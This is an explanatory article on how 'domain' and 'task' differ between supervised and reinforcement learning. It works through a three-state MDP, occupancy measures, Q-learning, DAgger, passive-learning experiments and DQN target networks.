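# Transfer learning in reinforcement learning: how "domain" and "task" differ from their supervised meanings

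## What are domains, tasks and decision problems?

Transfer learning is the use of what a computer program has learned on one problem, called the source, to learn another problem, called the target, faster, better or from less data. The target is the problem on which performance ultimately matters. A program that can already tell cats from dogs in photographs usually needs fewer labelled pictures to learn to tell wolves from foxes, and a robot that has practised walking in a simulator may need little practice on a real floor. But when the source and target have too little in common, transfer can make the program learn the target more slowly or less well than it would from scratch. Researchers call this negative transfer.

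The photographs are a case of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. The robot is a case of reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Reinforcement learning is best known from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) uses the formalism of reinforcement learning to describe the planning and learning methods behind such programs in common terms.

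Interest in transfer learning grew from about 1995, when a workshop on "Learning to Learn" gave machine-learning researchers a shared motive. Work on it has since appeared under many names, including lifelong learning, inductive transfer, multi-task learning and meta-learning. The terms "domain" and "task" have fairly stable meanings in supervised learning, but in papers on reinforcement learning their meanings vary from author to author.

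### Domain and task in supervised learning

The supervised vocabulary goes back to Pan and Yang's 2010 survey, *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, which defines a domain as a pair, {X, P(X)}. X is the input space, the set of all possible inputs, and P(X) is the marginal distribution, which gives the probability of each input. *Research Frontiers in Transfer Learning* (2019) uses the example of image classification, where X is the set of all possible images with a certain size and number of colour channels. Almost all of those images are visual noise that no camera will ever record, and P(X) is concentrated on the images that do occur, such as handwritten digits or street scenes.

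A task is also a pair, {Y, P(Y|X)}, where Y is the set of possible labels and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given an input. Pan and Yang first write the second component as a function f, which the learner must estimate from labeled examples, and then interpret f(x) as P(y|x). The probabilistic interpretation allows for inputs with no single right label, such as a handwritten digit that half of readers would take for a 1 and half for a 7.

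Transfer learning, as Pan and Yang define it, aims to improve the learning of the target's predictive function by using knowledge from the source domain and source task, where the domains or the tasks differ. (If neither differs, the problem is ordinary machine learning.) A domain and a task each have two components, so source and target can differ in four ways. The examples below come from Pan and Yang, who use document classification, and from *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020), which mostly uses customer reviews. The subscript s stands for source and t for target.

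| What differs | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | Xₛ ≠ Xₜ | English documents in the source, Arabic documents in the target |
| Distribution of inputs | Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X) | Hotel reviews in the source, restaurant reviews in the target |
| Label space | Yₛ ≠ Yₜ | Two classes in the source, ten in the target |
| Distribution of labels given inputs | Pₛ(Y∣X) ≠ Pₜ(Y∣X) | The same review counts as negative in the source and as neutral in the target |

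Pan and Yang's example of a change in P(Y|X) is documents whose classes are very unbalanced. Class balance is a property of the labels alone, but Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), links it to the other quantities. Suppose a program classifies hair colour in photographs, first from Italy and then from Norway, and that blond people look the same in both sets but are more common in the Norwegian one. A photograph of darkish hair that is hard to classify is then more likely to show a blond person in the Norwegian set, so P(Y|X) has changed. Blond heads also make up a larger share of the Norwegian inputs, so P(X) has changed too. Even in supervised learning, then, "domain" and "task" refer to distinct mathematical objects, but a single cause can change both.

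Transfer learning also has no standard technical definition yet, according to Suder, Xu and Dunson's *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023). They write that some authors use the term only for passing parameters from one model to another. Their own definition extends Pan and Yang's to several sources. It allows "knowledge" to be raw data from the source, a model that has already learned from such data, or, as a theoretical ideal, complete information about the source. In practice, researchers nearly always have one of the first two.

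### Three settings

Pan and Yang then sort transfer problems by whether the tasks match and by where labels exist.

In inductive transfer the target task differs from the source task, whether or not the domains differ. The learner needs at least some labelled target data, because the source cannot determine what the new labels mean. Sabatelli's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Deep Transfer Learning* (2022), gives the example of a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and then handwritten Japanese characters. Both collections consist of black and white images in the same format, so the input space is the same, but the labels change from digits to characters. P(X) also changes, because the characters look different from the digits, so both the task and the domain are new. When the source has plenty of labels, inductive transfer resembles multi-task learning, the joint learning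 of several tasks, except that only performance on the target matters.

In transductive transfer, the tasks are the same and the domains differ. The source has many labels and the target has none. Sabatelli's example is a network that has learned to name types of clothing in black and white pictures and must now name the same types in colour pictures. A colour image normally has three channels and a grey one has one, so by the strict definition the input space has changed. Copying each grey picture into three identical channels would make the input spaces the same, and the domains would then differ only in P(X).

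The remaining setting, unsupervised transfer, covers related but different tasks with no labels in either the source or the target, such as clustering or density estimation. In computer vision, "unsupervised domain adaptation" means that the source has labels and only the target lacks them. This is a transductive problem, and *Domain Adaptation for Visual Applications* (2017) warns against confusing it with unsupervised transfer. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023) uses a simpler division, in which task transfer changes only the task and domain transfer changes only the domain.

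### Why the supervised definitions work

Transductive transfer with one shared input space is closely related to covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outputs given inputs stays the same. This is the simplest kind of difference between source and target to handle, but the argument for this depends on a property of P(X) that is easy to overlook.

Let f be a classifier and let e(x) be the probability that f gives the wrong label for input x. That probability depends on f and on P(Y|X). Under covariate shift P(Y|X) is the same in source and target, so e(x) is the same too. Only the frequency of each x differs. The target error is therefore

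error on target = Σₓ Pₜ(x) · e(x) = Σₓ Pₛ(x) · [Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over source inputs, each weighted by Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x). If we know the weights, we can estimate the target error from source examples alone and train a classifier to make it small. Pan and Yang list such reweighting among the main techniques for reusing source data.

For example, suppose that 80% of the source photographs show clothes indoors and 20% show them outdoors, and that a classifier gets 5% of the indoor pictures and 30% of the outdoor pictures wrong. Its source error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. In the target the proportions are reversed, so its error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.25. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for indoor pictures and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for outdoor ones. Applying them to the source errors gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.30 = 0.25, which equals the target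 error. The method requires the source to contain every kind of input that the target contains, because no weight can make up for a picture that never appears.

The weights are ratios of two quantities that do not depend on f. If the programmer improves the classifier, the error on outdoor pictures falls but the weights do not change. The proportion of outdoor photographs was fixed before anyone wrote the program, and a classifier that mistakes a boot for a handbag still receives its next picture from the same distribution. Sabatelli therefore describes supervised training as static, since the data sit in fixed training, validation and test sets and the learning algorithm has no real interaction with them.

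The definition of a domain as {X, P(X)} assumes that the input distribution exists before the learner and does not respond to it. In most supervised problems this is close enough to true that nobody needs to mention it. A spam filter in daily use is close to an exception, since spammers rewrite their messages once the filter starts to catch them, and the definition has no symbol for that reaction.

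### Decision problems

Pan and Yang limited their survey to classification, regression and clustering, and left reinforcement learning aside. Reinforcement learning has no stock of labelled inputs. It has an environment in which the agent acts, and its standard mathematical form is the Markov decision process, or MDP:

MDP = (states, actions, P, R, γ, ρ)

- The states are the situations in which the agent can find itself, such as the positions on a board.
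- The actions are the choices open to it, which may vary from state to state.
- P is the dynamics: P(s'|s, a) is the probability that state s' comes next after action a in state s. It describes the environment's response to an action, and despite the shared letter it is not a distribution of inputs like P(X).
- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the number that the agent receives, on average, for taking action a in state s.
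- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- ρ (rho) is the distribution of starting states.

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, sets out the assumptions of this formalism. The agent observes the full state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. The dynamics and rewards stay the same over time. In reinforcement learning transfer, the last assumption fails because the agent learns in one MDP and then faces another.

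Authors do not quite agree on which components make up an MDP. Balloch leaves out γ because, in practice, researchers often tune it to suit the solution method. Sabatelli keeps γ but reports the objection that it corresponds to nothing in the real world. Neither includes ρ in the basic definition, although every episode (a single run from a starting state to an end) needs a starting state. These differences matter when someone sorts the components of an MDP into "domain" and "task", because a component that belongs to the method fits in neither.

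A small MDP with three states, A, B and C, is enough to introduce the other concepts. Each episode starts in A, where the action "left" leads to B and the action "right" leads to C, both with a reward of 0. In B, either action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In C, the agent can choose x or y, and either action ends the episode. Action x gives a reward of 0, while action y gives 3 in version 1 of the problem, 0.5 in version 2 and −1 in version 3. The discount factor is 1, so the return is the sum of the rewards.

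A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly a random one. The notation π(a|s) stands for the probability that the policy π picks action a in state s. "Go right in A, choose y in C" is a policy (with any choice at all in B), and so is "toss a coin everywhere". The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects from some moment on, each discounted by how long it takes to arrive:

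G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Going left from A gives rewards of 0 and then 1, so the undiscounted return is 1. With γ = 0.9 it would be 0.9. In this example every nonzero reward comes on the second step, so a smaller discount factor would shrink all the returns in the same proportion without changing their order.

The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, and to find one it helps to attach a number to each action. The Q-value of an action is the expected return after taking that action in a given state and following a given policy from then on:

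Q^π(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

The formula must include the policy because an action's value depends on what the agent does next. In version 1, going right from A is worth 3 to an agent that always picks y in C, and 1.5 to an agent that tosses a coin there.

Adding up whole futures for every action would be laborious. The Bellman equation, the basis of most methods in the field, avoids it by relating each Q-value to the Q-values one step later:

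Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s'|s, a) Σ π(a'|s') Q^π(s', a')

The first sum runs over the possible next states s' and the second over the actions a' available there. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever the agent does next. For the best possible policy, the average over next actions gives way to a maximum, since the best policy takes the best action:

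Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s'|s, a) max Q∗(s', a')

We can use this equation to solve the three-state problem backwards. We first find which action in C gives the higher reward, then use that reward in the equation for A.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for y in C | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Best action in C | y | y | x |
| Q∗(A, left) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q∗(A, right) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
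| Best action in A | right | left | left |
| Best return from A | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In version 1 the best policy is to go right and then pick y, for a return of 3. In versions 2 and 3 it is to go left, for a return of 1. The best action in C differs between versions 2 and 3, but an agent that follows the best policy from A never reaches C in either.

### Learning by trying

The backward calculation needs P and R, and a reinforcement learning agent usually knows neither, so it has to estimate Q-values from experience. An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate may never find out that another action is better, a problem that ordinary supervised learning does not have.

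Suppose that in version 1 the agent has gone left once, which paid 1, and has gone right once and chosen x, which paid 0. Going by those estimates it will turn left for ever and collect a third of what it could. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent mostly follows its estimates and now and then acts at random:

action = the one with the highest Q(s, a), with probability 1 − ε; a random one, with probability ε

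If ε is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent takes the one that looks worse 5% of the time. To discover the reward of 3, it must turn right when left looks better and then try y when it would otherwise repeat x. The probability of both is 0.05 × 0.05, or once in 400 episodes on average. Programmers often start with ε close to 1 and lower it towards 0 as the estimates improve. Balloch judges that simple random exploration is enough where the environment gives frequent feedback. It is not reliable where the only signal is success or failure at the very end. The small example suggests why, since each further step that the agent must get right by luck makes success many times less likely.

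Random steps raise a question about what the agent is estimating. One answer is the value of its own behaviour, random steps included. The other is the value of the best behaviour, whatever the agent happens to be doing while it learns. Two classic algorithms differ on exactly this point. Both nudge an old estimate towards a new one, by a fraction α (alpha) that programmers call the learning rate:

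SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

In SARSA, named after the quantities it uses (state, action, reward, state, action), a' is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning's update uses the highest estimate for the next state, whichever action the agent takes there. The Bellman target is the reward plus the discounted next value, and each update moves the estimate towards it.

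With ε fixed at 0.1, SARSA's estimate of the value of going right in version 1 will approach about 2.85, since the agent picks x by accident in 5% of its visits to C. Q-learning's estimate will approach 3. Sabatelli notes that Q-learning with a separate entry for each state and action converges to Q∗ even if the agent behaves entirely at random, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. SARSA reaches Q∗ only if exploration also fades over time.

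SARSA is an on-policy method because the agent learns about the policy that produces its data. Q-learning is off-policy, which means the data may come from a different policy, called the behaviour policy. This could be an older version of the same agent, another agent or a human. Many modern systems rely on this to store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random draws from it. According to Balloch, they do this to use each piece of experience more than once and to break up the strong correlation between one moment and the next.

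Off-policy learning also matters for transfer because experience from a source problem nearly always comes from a policy that suited that problem. An agent that learned in version 2 will have gone left in most of its episodes. If the problem then changes to version 1, the agent's memory will contain a lot of data about B, which has not changed, and very little about C, where the 3 now is.

Versions 1, 2 and 3 have the same states, actions, dynamics, discount factor and starting state, and differ in a single reward. In supervised terms they resemble three tasks in one domain, except that a supervised domain includes a distribution of inputs, P(X), and an MDP does not. The starting distribution ρ determines only where an episode begins. How often the agent visits B or C after that depends on both its policy and the dynamics (researchers call the resulting frequencies an occupancy measure).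 The best policy for version 1 never visits B, while the best policy for the other two never visits C, so changing the reward can also change which inputs matter. Applying the supervised terms to reinforcement learning therefore requires deciding which components of an MDP make up its domain, which make up its task, and what takes the place of P(X).

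## Why is there no fixed input distribution in reinforcement learning?

The nearest equivalent of P(X) in a Markov decision process is the occupancy measure, the share of time the agent spends in each state. That share depends on the policy the agent is learning, so the distribution of its inputs changes as the policy improves.

### The occupancy measure

Let dₜ(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. An episode begins with a draw from the starting distribution ρ, and each later distribution follows from the one before it:

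d₁(s) = ρ(s)

dₜ₊₁(s') = Σₛ Σₐ dₜ(s) · π(a|s) · P(s'|s, a)

The second line adds up every route into s'. Each route is the chance of being in some state s, times the chance that the policy picks action a there, times the chance that the environment then moves to s'. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, average these distributions over the T steps of an episode, which gives the simplest form of the occupancy measure:

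d^π(s) = (1/T) Σₜ dₜ(s)

Multiplying d^π(s) by π(a|s) gives the frequency of each state-action pair. Of the distributions in these formulas, only ρ does not depend on the policy.

The three-state problem lasts two steps. The agent always starts in A, so A accounts for half of all state visits, and the policy determines how the other half is split between B and C. An agent that prefers left but explores with ε = 0.1 goes right 5% of the time, so C accounts for 2.5% of visits.

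| Policy in A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left, with ε = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 |

If we read the supervised definition literally, with d^π in place of P(X), these are three different domains, even though the environment is the same in every row. The environment can also change without changing d^π. If a programmer changed what happens after C, an agent that always goes left would have the same occupancy as before.

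Reweighting for covariate shift is also harder in reinforcement learning because the weights depend on the policy. In the example of indoor and outdoor photographs, the weights stayed at 0.25 and 4 however good the classifier became. Suppose the data come from the agent in the last row and we want to know how an agent that always goes right would do. The weight for C is 0.5/0.025 = 20 and the weight for B is 0. Any other policy has different weights, so they change every time the agent improves. With data from the agent that always goes left, the weight for C would be 0.5/0, so reweighting is impossible. In larger problems, the occupancies are not known. Ross and colleagues point out that when the dynamics are unknown and complex, the only way to learn about a policy's distribution of states is to run the policy.

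Other authors average differently. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) discounts later visits, to match a discounted return:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π), with t starting at 0

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares these discounted frequencies with undiscounted ones for a machine whose engine the owner can replace. Under the best policy, the machine is in good condition 66.67% of the time in the long run. The discounted figure is 68.97% if the machine starts in good condition, because discounting gives the starting state more weight.

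For processes that never end, the natural average is over an unlimited number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) shows that this average does not depend on the starting distribution if the dynamics are "unichain", which roughly means that under any policy the agent settles into a single recurring set of states. The starting distribution is the only input distribution that is independent of the policy, so under this condition no policy-independent input distribution affects the average.

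### Data that move with the learner

Most theory of supervised learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and gives no information about the others. Data in reinforcement learning are neither independent nor identically distributed. Balloch, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Exploration for Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the agent sampling its environment by acting in it, which makes the distribution of its data depend on its policy and exploration method. Similarly, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot's stream of sensor data as shaped by its own movements.

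Inputs within an episode are not independent. An agent that has just gone right from A will be in C next, and a robot's camera records almost the same image from one moment to the next. A thousand consecutive frames therefore contain far less information than a thousand photographs of different rooms.

The distribution also changes from one episode to the next, even when the environment stays the same. Suppose an agent learns version 1 of the three-state problem, where going right and choosing y gives a reward of 3. At first it acts at random, and B and C each take up 0.25 of its steps. It then comes to prefer left, perhaps because its first visits to C gave no reward, and with ε at 0.1 the share of C falls to 0.025. Later it finds the reward of 3 and comes to prefer right, so C rises to 0.475 and B falls to 0.025.

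A replay buffer softens both problems but does not produce a fixed distribution. It holds a mixture of the occupancies of the policies that filled it:

d^buffer(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ · d^πᵢ(s), where wᵢ is the share of the data that came from policy πᵢ

If the buffer holds equal amounts of data from each of the three phases, B and C each have a share of 0.25, the same as if the agent had always chosen by coin toss. But the agent now training on this mixture encounters C nineteen times as often as B. The mixture also keeps changing, because the buffer has a limited size and new experience replaces old.

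### Contextual bandits

A contextual bandit has a fixed input distribution but differs from supervised learning in other ways. The agent sees an input, called the context, chooses an action and receives a reward. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the problem as one where the rewards depend on the actions but the contexts do not. *Beam Selection in ISAC using Contextual Bandit with Multi-modal Transformer* (2025) treats the choice of a radio beam as a contextual bandit, assuming that the state at each time step is independent of the others.

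The occupancy measure of a contextual bandit is ρ(s) · π(a|s). The first factor plays the same role as P(X), since no policy can change it. The second factor is the agent's policy, which determines which outcomes the agent observes. In supervised learning, the label "boot" on a photograph also implies that "handbag" would have been wrong, whereas a bandit agent observes only the reward of the action it took. If every episode of version 1 started in C, an agent that always chose x would receive a reward of 0 each time and, even after a million episodes, would have no evidence that y gives a reward of 3.

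Reweighting is still fairly easy here because the context distribution cancels. The weight is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy chose y 5% of the time and the new one always chooses it, the weight is 20. In the full three-state problem, the weight for a whole episode is the product of these ratios over its steps. An old policy that prefers left and x, with ε = 0.1, gets the 3 in only one episode in 400 on average. If the new policy always goes right and picks y, the weight for that episode is 400.

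### Small errors over many steps

Imitation learning isolates the effect of a changing input distribution, because it keeps the supervised label. An expert, such as a human driver, demonstrates a task, and the learner trains to predict the expert's action in each state. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is plain supervised learning on the expert's records. The label for each state is the action the expert would take there, so only the input distribution can cause problems. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that it does, because the learned policy influences the states on which it is later tested.

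Suppose that the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε on average, measured on states that the expert visits (this ε is an error rate, not the exploration rate). An episode has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If the inputs were fixed, mistakes would add up to about Tε. But the learner stays on the expert's distribution only until its first mistake. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ, the error rate at that step, and after it the learner may be in states that no demonstration contains, where every remaining step can cost 1. The extra cost is therefore at most

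Σₜ εₜ · T = T · (Tε) = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.1% and episodes of 100 steps, a classifier on fixed inputs would make 0.1 mistakes per episode. A learner that never recovers from its first mistake loses about 4.9 steps. Doubling the episode length doubles the classifier's mistakes to 0.2 but almost quadruples the learner's loss, to about 18.8 steps. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of the episode length T.

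Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data from the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert acts, and the learner trains on the expert's states and actions.
2. The learned policy acts, and the programmer records the states it visits.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those states, and these pairs join the dataset.
4. The learner trains again on the whole dataset, and the process returns to step 2.

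At the end the programmer keeps the policy that does best on validation data. With enough rounds and enough data in each, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where T is the length of the episode, ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u does not grow with T, and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If the expert could not recover, as in the calculation above, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of behaviour cloning.

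Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. When they trained a linear controller by behaviour cloning, more laps from the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get out of trouble. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, a position missing from the expert's data. DAgger's players got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those positions and the players learned to get free.

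Their third test was handwriting recognition, where the learner read each word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help predict the next letter. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. One that trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the learner's own guesses, got 85.5%. The gains are modest, and Ross and colleagues observe that the policy influences only a small part of the input. Of the 154 input features, 26 encode the previous guess and the other 128 are pixels, which the learner's guesses don't affect.

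DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that this is often not feasible. When the expert is a human working with a physical robot, constantly switching control between them makes the system oscillate and corrections hard to give, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026). The HG-DAgger variant lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

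The T² figure is a worst case, and recent theory has narrowed the conditions under which it applies. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, describe a result that behaviour cloning with a suitable loss function needs no more demonstrations for long episodes than for short ones, and that online methods cannot beat it in the worst case. The result assumes that the total reward does not grow with episode length and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. It is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given, because longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps and so can lower that rate.

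In practice, online methods still often do better. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that when the learner could not see everything the expert saw, the error of behaviour cloning grew strongly with the length of the episode, and DAgger's grew less. It suggests that errors compound more because of this mismatch than because of a shortage of data. Sriraman and colleagues offer another reason, which is that the expert sometimes errs. If a share η of the expert's behaviour is noise, the number of demonstrations that behaviour cloning needs grows like (1 − η)^−T, where T is the length of the episode. At η = 0.2, each further step multiplies the requirement by 1.25, or by about 70,000 over 50 steps. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states it reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only as a power of T.

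### Learning from another agent's experience

Without an expert, an agent has to learn from rewards. Q-learning with a separate entry for each state and action can do this from another agent's data, as long as that agent keeps trying every action in every state. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested whether this holds when a neural network estimates the Q-values. The idea came from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only that kitten developed adequate vision.

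In the "tandem" version for machines, two networks with the same architecture started from different random weights. The active network played an Atari game and learned in the usual way. The passive network trained on the same batches of data in the same order, but played only when the experimenters measured its score. The main experiment covered 57 games, and each run lasted 200 million steps.

The passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for its twin. After 100 million steps, the two networks assigned their highest Q-values to different actions in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, on average across the games. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some Q-values, and the overestimates grew during training.

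Ostrovski and colleagues then varied the set-up to find the cause, mostly on four of the games.

| Change | Effect on the passive network |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the active network's Bellman targets | The gap narrows only slightly |
| The active agent explores more at random | It reaches a larger fraction of the active agent's score |
| It draws on a larger replay buffer | It falls behind more slowly, but still falls behind |
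| It makes more updates on the same data | It does worse |
| 10–20% of its data come from its own play | The gap narrows substantially |
| Half of its data come from its own play | The gap disappears |
| It shares all but the last layer with the active network | It matches the active network |

The first row is the most surprising because both networks receive the same inputs and targets. Faulty targets can therefore make the problem worse but cannot be its main cause. Ostrovski and colleagues blame the combination of narrow data and a flexible network. An active agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its data contain little about the alternatives, and the passive network has to extrapolate their values. If it slightly overestimates one of them, it will choose that action when it plays. An active agent that made the same error would try the action, see a poor result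 and correct its estimate, but the passive network's training data never include the results of its own errors.

In a harsher version, the "forked tandem", the experimenters trained one agent to a high standard and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on data from the original's play. Source and target were very close, with the same game, the same starting weights and data from the copy's own initial policy. The copy's score still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

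Performance even fell when the experimenters replaced Q-learning with plain regression on the returns that the frozen agent obtained. This is ordinary supervised learning with a fixed input distribution, and it succeeded by the supervised measure, lowering the prediction error on the data. Performance collapsed when the network used its predictions to choose actions, which led it to states and actions that the data barely covered. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. Their comparison with earlier work suggests a limit to this, because Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues obtained strong results in 2020 by training on all 200 million steps of an agent's history, whereas the tandem experiments normally used a buffer of the last million. Theoretical work on learning from fixed data studies how much coverage is enough.

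*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) ran the tandem with two different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, and the passive agent again tended to do worse. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that a single update on 32 steps of experience changes the preferred action in a significant proportion of all states. An active agent quickly collects data about the consequences of these changes but a passive one does not, which may explain why even a copy of a good policy drifts away from the original.

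*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) let the passive agent play in 10% of the episodes and gave both agents the same pooled data, but the passive agent still did significantly worse. This matters for a common exploration method in which several agents take turns acting and all learn from the shared data. With ten agents, each generates only about a tenth of the data it learns from, much like the passive agent.

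## What takes the place of the label?

In supervised learning, each label belongs to a single input, and the programmer has it before training starts. Reinforcement learning has four candidates for the label Y in P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given inputs: the one-step outcome of an action, the best action, the Q-value of a policy and the optimal Q-value. Only the one-step outcome behaves like a supervised label, and it doesn't specify how the agent should act. The other three do, but they depend on what happens after the input.

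### Four candidates

The one-step outcome, P(s', r|s, a), is the probability of each next state and reward after an action. The environment fixes it regardless of the agent's policy, and each action the agent takes gives one sample of it. A program could learn it by ordinary supervised learning, with the state and action as the input and the next state and reward as the label. But in all three versions of the three-state problem, going right from A leads to C with a reward of 0, which doesn't help the agent decide whether to go right.

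In imitation learning, an expert supplies the best action as the label. The label doesn't include how much worse the other actions are. For example, the best action in A is left in both version 2 and version 3, but going right is worth 0.5 in version 2 and 0 in version 3.

The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, so it changes with the policy. In version 1, going right from A is worth 0 if the agent then picks x in C and 3 if it picks y. The label therefore depends on a choice the agent has not yet made. If the agent tosses a coin in C, half of its trips to the right return 0 and half return 3. This resembles the handwritten digit that half of readers take for a 1 and half for a 7, except that the agent can remove the ambiguity by changing its behaviour.

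The optimal Q-value, Q∗, does not depend on what the agent does, because it is defined by the best possible choices from the next step on. It still depends on a policy, the best one for the particular decision problem.

| Candidate | Version 1 | Version 2 | Depends on the agent's policy? | Depends on later events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step outcome of going right from A | C, reward 0 | C, reward 0 | No | No |
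| Best action in A | right | left | No | Yes |
| Q-value of going right, if the agent picks x in C | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Q-value of going right, if the agent picks y in C | 3 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal Q-value of going right | 3 | 0.5 | No | Yes |

### Changes that travel backwards

When the payoff for y in C falls from 3 to 0.5, the best action in A switches from right to left, although both actions in A still lead to the same states as before and still give a reward of 0. In supervised learning, this would be like the correct label for one photograph changing from "boot" to "handbag" because somebody had relabelled a different photograph.

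Changing a single reward can change the labels of every state on the way to it. If the agent will collect a payoff k steps later, a change of 2.5 in that payoff changes the current Q-value by γᵏ × 2.5. Ten steps before the payoff, the change is still 0.87 with γ = 0.9 and 2.26 with γ = 0.99.

The formula also makes the discount factor part of the label, so changing it changes the label even when the environment stays the same. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 eleven steps later. With γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth 2.69 and the agent should wait, but with γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.94 and the agent should take the immediate reward.

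### Labels that move during training

An agent that learns Q∗ by regression needs a label for each state and action it has tried. Chai, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, write the ideal label as

y = r + γ max Q∗(s', a')

and point out that the agent observes only r. The rest depends on the function that it is trying to learn. If every episode has a fixed number of steps, the agent can start with the last one, where the label is just the reward, and work backwards, as in the earlier solution of the three-state problem. Otherwise it usually puts its current estimate of Q in place of Q∗, which gives the Bellman target.

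Suppose an agent in version 1 has stored one trip from A to C, all its estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The Bellman target for going right is then 0. After the agent first tries y in C, its estimate for y rises to 1.5, and so does the target for the stored trip. After two more tries the target is 2.625, and with further tries it approaches 3. The stored experience has not changed, but its label now exceeds 1, the value of going left, so going right now looks better in A.

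With a separate entry for each state and action, each update changes only one estimate. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so moving the estimate for A towards its target can also change the estimate for C, and with it the target. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) cites a 1997 proof by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy that this feedback can make the estimates unstable or even divergent. The usual remedy comes from the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. It trains on random draws from a replay buffer and computes the labels with a second network:

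1. A frozen copy of the main network, called the target network, computes the label r + γ max Q(s', a') for each stored step, or just r if the episode ended there.
2. The agent adjusts the main network to bring its estimates closer to those labels.
3. After a fixed number of steps, the agent copies the main network's weights into the target network.

In DQN, the labels for stored steps stay fixed until the network's weights are copied to the target network, when they change abruptly. Between copies, the network is doing ordinary regression. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises care in describing DQN as supervised regression, because the agent's behaviour generates the inputs and its own value estimates generate the labels.

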